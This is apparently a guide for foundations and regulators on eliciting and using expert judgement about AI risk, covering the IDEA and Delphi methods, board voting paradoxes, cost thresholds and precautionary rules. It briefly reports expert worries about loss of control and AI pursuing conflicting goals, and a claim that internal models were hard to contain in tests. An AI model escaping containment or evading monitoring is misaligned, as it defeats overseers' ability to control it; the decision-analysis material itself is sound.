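If nobody has surveyed experts on an organization's question, the organization can survey them itself. One way is a Delphi study, in which experts answer each round of questions privately, so they feel less pressure to agree than they would in an ordinary meeting.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds a conversation between two private rounds. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, explain how to use it for trials of treatments for rare diseases, where data are also scarce:

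1. The organizers recruit 10 to 20 experts and send them a file of the existing evidence.
2. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and a probability that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest.
3. A facilitator shows everyone the answers, without names, and asks why they differ.
4. Each expert privately answers again.
5. An analyst combines the second set of answers, for example by averaging them.

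The experts don't have to agree. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants used the protocol to reach a shared understanding of terms but deliberately didn't seek consensus, so that peer pressure wouldn't distort anyone's scores.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on questions about the Great Barrier Reef, 13 of which had answers within months. They divided 76 participants into eight groups, and 58 people stayed for the second round. By then, six of the eight group averages were more accurate than three quarters of the individuals. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate after the discussion, 36 became more accurate. Some were correcting a mistake. One participant had predicted that divers would count an average of 60 starfish per survey tow at a particular reef, then corrected this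 to 0.6, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

The exercise took five weeks and needed little more than email and a conference call. However, it had no comparison group that revised its answers without a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from people reconsidering their answers. The reef has many monitoring programs, while there is no past data for estimating the risk of extinction from AI. For that risk, the protocol can clear up misunderstandings and bring out people's reasons, but nobody knows whether it makes their estimates more accurate.

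The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* was much larger. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries and answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI's lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. The table shows the average chance they gave to catastrophic harm from each of five risks.

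| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe AI | 16.6% | 7% |

A regulator can't work out an overall risk from these figures, because the experts didn't estimate the combined chance and the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the 18 risks that scored at least 10% were independent, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or more. If they overlapped completely, that chance could be as low as 21.5%.

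The panel may also have been more worried than other experts. The researchers could track 826 invitations, and 163 of those (20%) led to completed surveys. Other participants volunteered on a public form or came through the researchers' professional networks. The researchers acknowledge that volunteers may be unusually concerned, and that people may worry most about their own specialty.

After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about catastrophe. They agreed more about who is most vulnerable (AI users and the public) and who is most responsible for prevention (developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies). But the researchers note that disputes about responsibility are largely about values, so a regulator shouldn't cite the panel's ratings as a technical finding.

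### How advisers get chosen

Choosing an advisory panel can introduce the same selection effects as collecting signatures for an open letter. A foundation might ask a program officer for names, then ask those people to suggest colleagues. An officer who used to work in AI safety will probably assemble a panel that is worried about AI risk, and one from a software company may assemble a relaxed one. Readers of the panel's report will see only the members' titles and affiliations, not how they were chosen.

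Recommendations from colleagues are not a reliable guide to accuracy either. When Hemming and colleagues asked their participants to name experts on the reef, they named 85 men and 37 women. Yet the women who took part were slightly more accurate on average. Participants also gave ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time. The women's ranges did so 81% of the time and the men's 61%, though the women's were also a little wider. Nobody had recommended the most accurate participants, and neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy.

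A better method is to write down who is eligible, list the people who qualify and invite some of them at random. Jiang and colleagues suggest random selection where there are enough experts. They also recommend paying participants and recording why people decline. If several people decline because they find the question absurd, the panel will lack sceptics it needs. The foundation should leave out anyone who might receive the grants under discussion.

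The panel needn't be large. On the reef questions, groups of five to nine did as well as all 58 participants combined. But about a quarter of the participants dropped out after the first round, so an organization should recruit 10 to 12 people to be sure of keeping enough.

### When a board's votes contradict each other

After hearing the experts, the trustees still have to combine their own opinions. Suppose Ada, Bill and Cho agree that the foundation should fund a research program only if AI poses a serious risk and the research would reduce it.

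| | AI poses a serious risk | The research would reduce it | Fund the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bill | Yes | No | No |
| Cho | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each trustee's views are consistent, but the board accepts both reasons for the grant and then refuses to make it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that no voting rule can always avoid such contradictions if it allows members to hold any consistent opinions, treats all members alike, treats all propositions alike and gives a verdict on each.

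Using probabilities reduces the contradiction but doesn't remove it. If every "yes" stands for 90% and every "no" for 10%, the trustees' probabilities that both statements are true are 81%, 9% and 9%, which average 33%. But if the board first averages the trustees' probabilities for each statement, it gets 63% for each, and multiplying these gives 40%.

If the board votes on the reasons and accepts whatever follows, it will fund the research, but if it votes only on the grant, it won't. Voting on the reasons suits a regulator, which has to publish a coherent justification. It also rewards tactical voting, since Bill could block the grant by pretending to doubt the risk. Voting only on the grant avoids this but leaves the board with no shared explanation for its decision. The board couldn't truthfully write in its minutes that it doubts the risk. The trustees should choose a method before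 anyone knows how they will vote.

### Deciding while experts disagree

Disagreement about a probability matters to a board only if it could change the decision. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit (say, $1 million) and halves the chance, p, of losing 50 units. On average it saves 50 × p ÷ 2, or 25p, so it is worth buying if 25p is greater than 1, which means that p must be above 4%. In general:

threshold probability = cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed)

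The trustees' estimates range from 0.4% to 25%, so some fall below the 4% threshold and others above it. The safeguard saves 0.1 units on average at the lowest estimate and 6.25 at the highest. With different costs and benefits, the whole range can fall on one side of the threshold.

| Cost | Loss | Share of the risk removed | Worth buying above | Verdict for 0.4% to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | One half | 4% | Depends on the estimate |
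| 0.05 | 50 | One half | 0.2% | Buy at every estimate |
| 7 | 50 | One half | 28% | Refuse at every estimate |
| 1 | 1,000 | One half | 0.2% | Buy at every estimate |
| 1 | 50 | One twentieth | 40% | Refuse at every estimate |

A board can sometimes act without settling a dispute between experts by looking for a cheaper measure. A regulator that can't justify a costly rule at the lowest estimates of the risk may still be able to justify drafting the rule and training inspectors, so that it could act quickly later.

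The share of the risk that a measure would remove deserves as much attention as the risk's probability. The Delphi panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by nearly half, from 21.5% to 12%, under pragmatic safeguards. But that drop assumed efforts by organizations and governments in general. The researchers did not ask which measures would work, and they warn that experts may have imagined different policies. One foundation's grant will remove a far smaller share, so experts who agree that the risk is high may still be wrong to recommend the grant.

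If the range still spans the threshold, the trustees have to rely on their working figure. The safeguard saves about 2.1 units at 8.3% but only 0.9 at 3.7%, so their choice of pooling rule determines their decision, and they should record this in the minutes.

They can also calculate how much to spend on settling the dispute before they decide. Suppose they think 0.4% and 25% are equally likely to be right. Buying the safeguard immediately gains 2.2 units on average after its cost. Finding out which figure is right, and buying only if it is 25%, would gain an average of 2.6 before paying for the study. They should therefore pay no more than about 0.45 units for a study, even one certain to give the answer. No study is likely to be that conclusive, judging by how little the adversarial collaboration achieved.

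### Expected value and precaution

The threshold calculation is an example of expected-value reasoning, which weights each outcome by its probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that an event with low probability but very high severity can be as worrying as a more likely one. In a world of 8 billion people, a 0.4% chance of extinction amounts to 32 million expected deaths.

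Critics object that a large enough loss can justify almost anything. Someone who imagines a loss a million times greater can defend the same spending with a probability a million times smaller, and experts' smallest probability estimates are the least reliable. The method also gives a disputed estimate of 8% the same weight as an 8% failure rate that engineers have measured.

Precautionary rules depend less on exact probabilities. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. That principle is hard to dispute, but it doesn't specify how much to spend.

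A stronger rule forbids an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 calls for something close to this. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong precautionary rules forbid every option, because precautions carry risks too. Halting AI development might delay medical treatments or give less careful developers the lead, and nobody can show that a halt would be safe.

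Another rule, called maximin, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Because it ignores probabilities, a one-in-a-trillion catastrophe could determine the choice. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits it to cases where the threats are realistic, nobody has reliable probabilities for them, and the people deciding care little about what they would gain by taking the risk. Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are unreliable, but many people care a great deal about AI's benefits, so the rule doesn't clearly apply.

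Regulators of dangerous industries often set a limit on tolerable risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that under many of these limits, a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked more than 100 national security practitioners to estimate the catastrophic risk from AI and to give the highest risk they would accept. Most gave an estimate at or above their own limit. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, supported the survey.

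Asking for both numbers is good practice because the limit is a value judgment that trustees can make themselves. If they set it at 0.1%, every estimate in their range exceeds it, but at 1% the experts' disagreement matters. Exceeding the limit shows only that a risk is unacceptable, not that any available measure would reduce it.

Expected value works better for a foundation choosing between grants, because the foundation has to compare what the same money would achieve in each. A limit on acceptable risk suits a regulator deciding whether to permit something irreversible, since the people exposed to the risk may not be the ones who benefit.

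### How official bodies report disagreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. Its *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2017) tells IPCC authors to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, confidence and likelihood. Confidence, which runs from "very low" to "very high", describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, so "likely" means at least 66% and "unlikely" at most 33%. Previously, according to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), one working group had mainly used likelihood, another had described only evidence and agreement, and a third had combined confidence with likelihood.

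The distinction is useful because the same probability can rest on very different evidence. A coin's 50% chance of landing heads deserves very high confidence, while the foundation's 8% deserves low confidence because the evidence is limited and the experts disagree. But the IPCC's likelihood terms would be a poor way to report the trustees' range, because every figure from 0.4% to 25% counts as "unlikely" and the word would hide a difference that could reverse their decision. Hemming and colleagues also criticize the IPCC for asking groups of experts to reach consensus while giving little advice on how to do so.

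In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that experts disagree about loss of control. Some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others consider them implausible, because they think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Bengio and colleagues don't give a probability or say how many experts hold each view.

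The previous year's edition was slightly more informative. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes it as saying that some experts thought loss of control within several years was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others saw it as a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because of its severity.

The 2026 report gives no single probability, which is reasonable when nobody can test one, but without even a range it is hard to use for a budget. Its analysis of the causes is more helpful. Bengio and colleagues explain that loss of control would require AI systems with sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives them the opportunity. A board can ask its advisers about each of these separately.

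The organization should also check the date of the evidence. The report covers work published before December 2025 and concludes that current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control. By November 2026, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were describing internal models that had been hard to contain in tests. A board can't assume that the report's conclusion about "current" systems applies to those models.

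### What the organization can say in public

An organization that endorses an open letter accepts the letter's text and becomes one of the signatories other people will count. If it signed mainly because experts had signed, its name is not new evidence about the risk, though readers may treat it as such. A foundation can still endorse a letter because it supports the policy, but it should give that as its reason. A regulator has more reason to refuse, because a company could later argue that the regulator had made up its mind before hearing the company's case.

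Reporting that experts are divided commits an organization to much less, but it can still mislead. A campaigner could have called climate scientists divided even though nearly all the most published ones agreed about the cause of global warming. The organization should therefore give figures, name the groups and report what they were asked. The foundation could write, "In a 2023 survey, 38% of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of extremely bad long-run outcomes from advanced AI at 10% or more, and 62% put it lower."

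An organization should take similar care when it cites an official report. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, but the panel gave only technical feedback and the report makes no policy recommendations. A board can't honestly cite the report's mention of a risk as evidence that 30 governments support the board's position on it.

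The foundation can announce a decision without claiming to have settled the dispute. If it chooses a measure that is worth its cost at every estimate in the range, it can say: "Experts disagree widely about this risk. We are funding the work because we think it is worth the money even at the lowest estimate we found." If the decision depends on the 8% figure, the foundation should publish it with its range and date, and explain that the trustees chose the weights.
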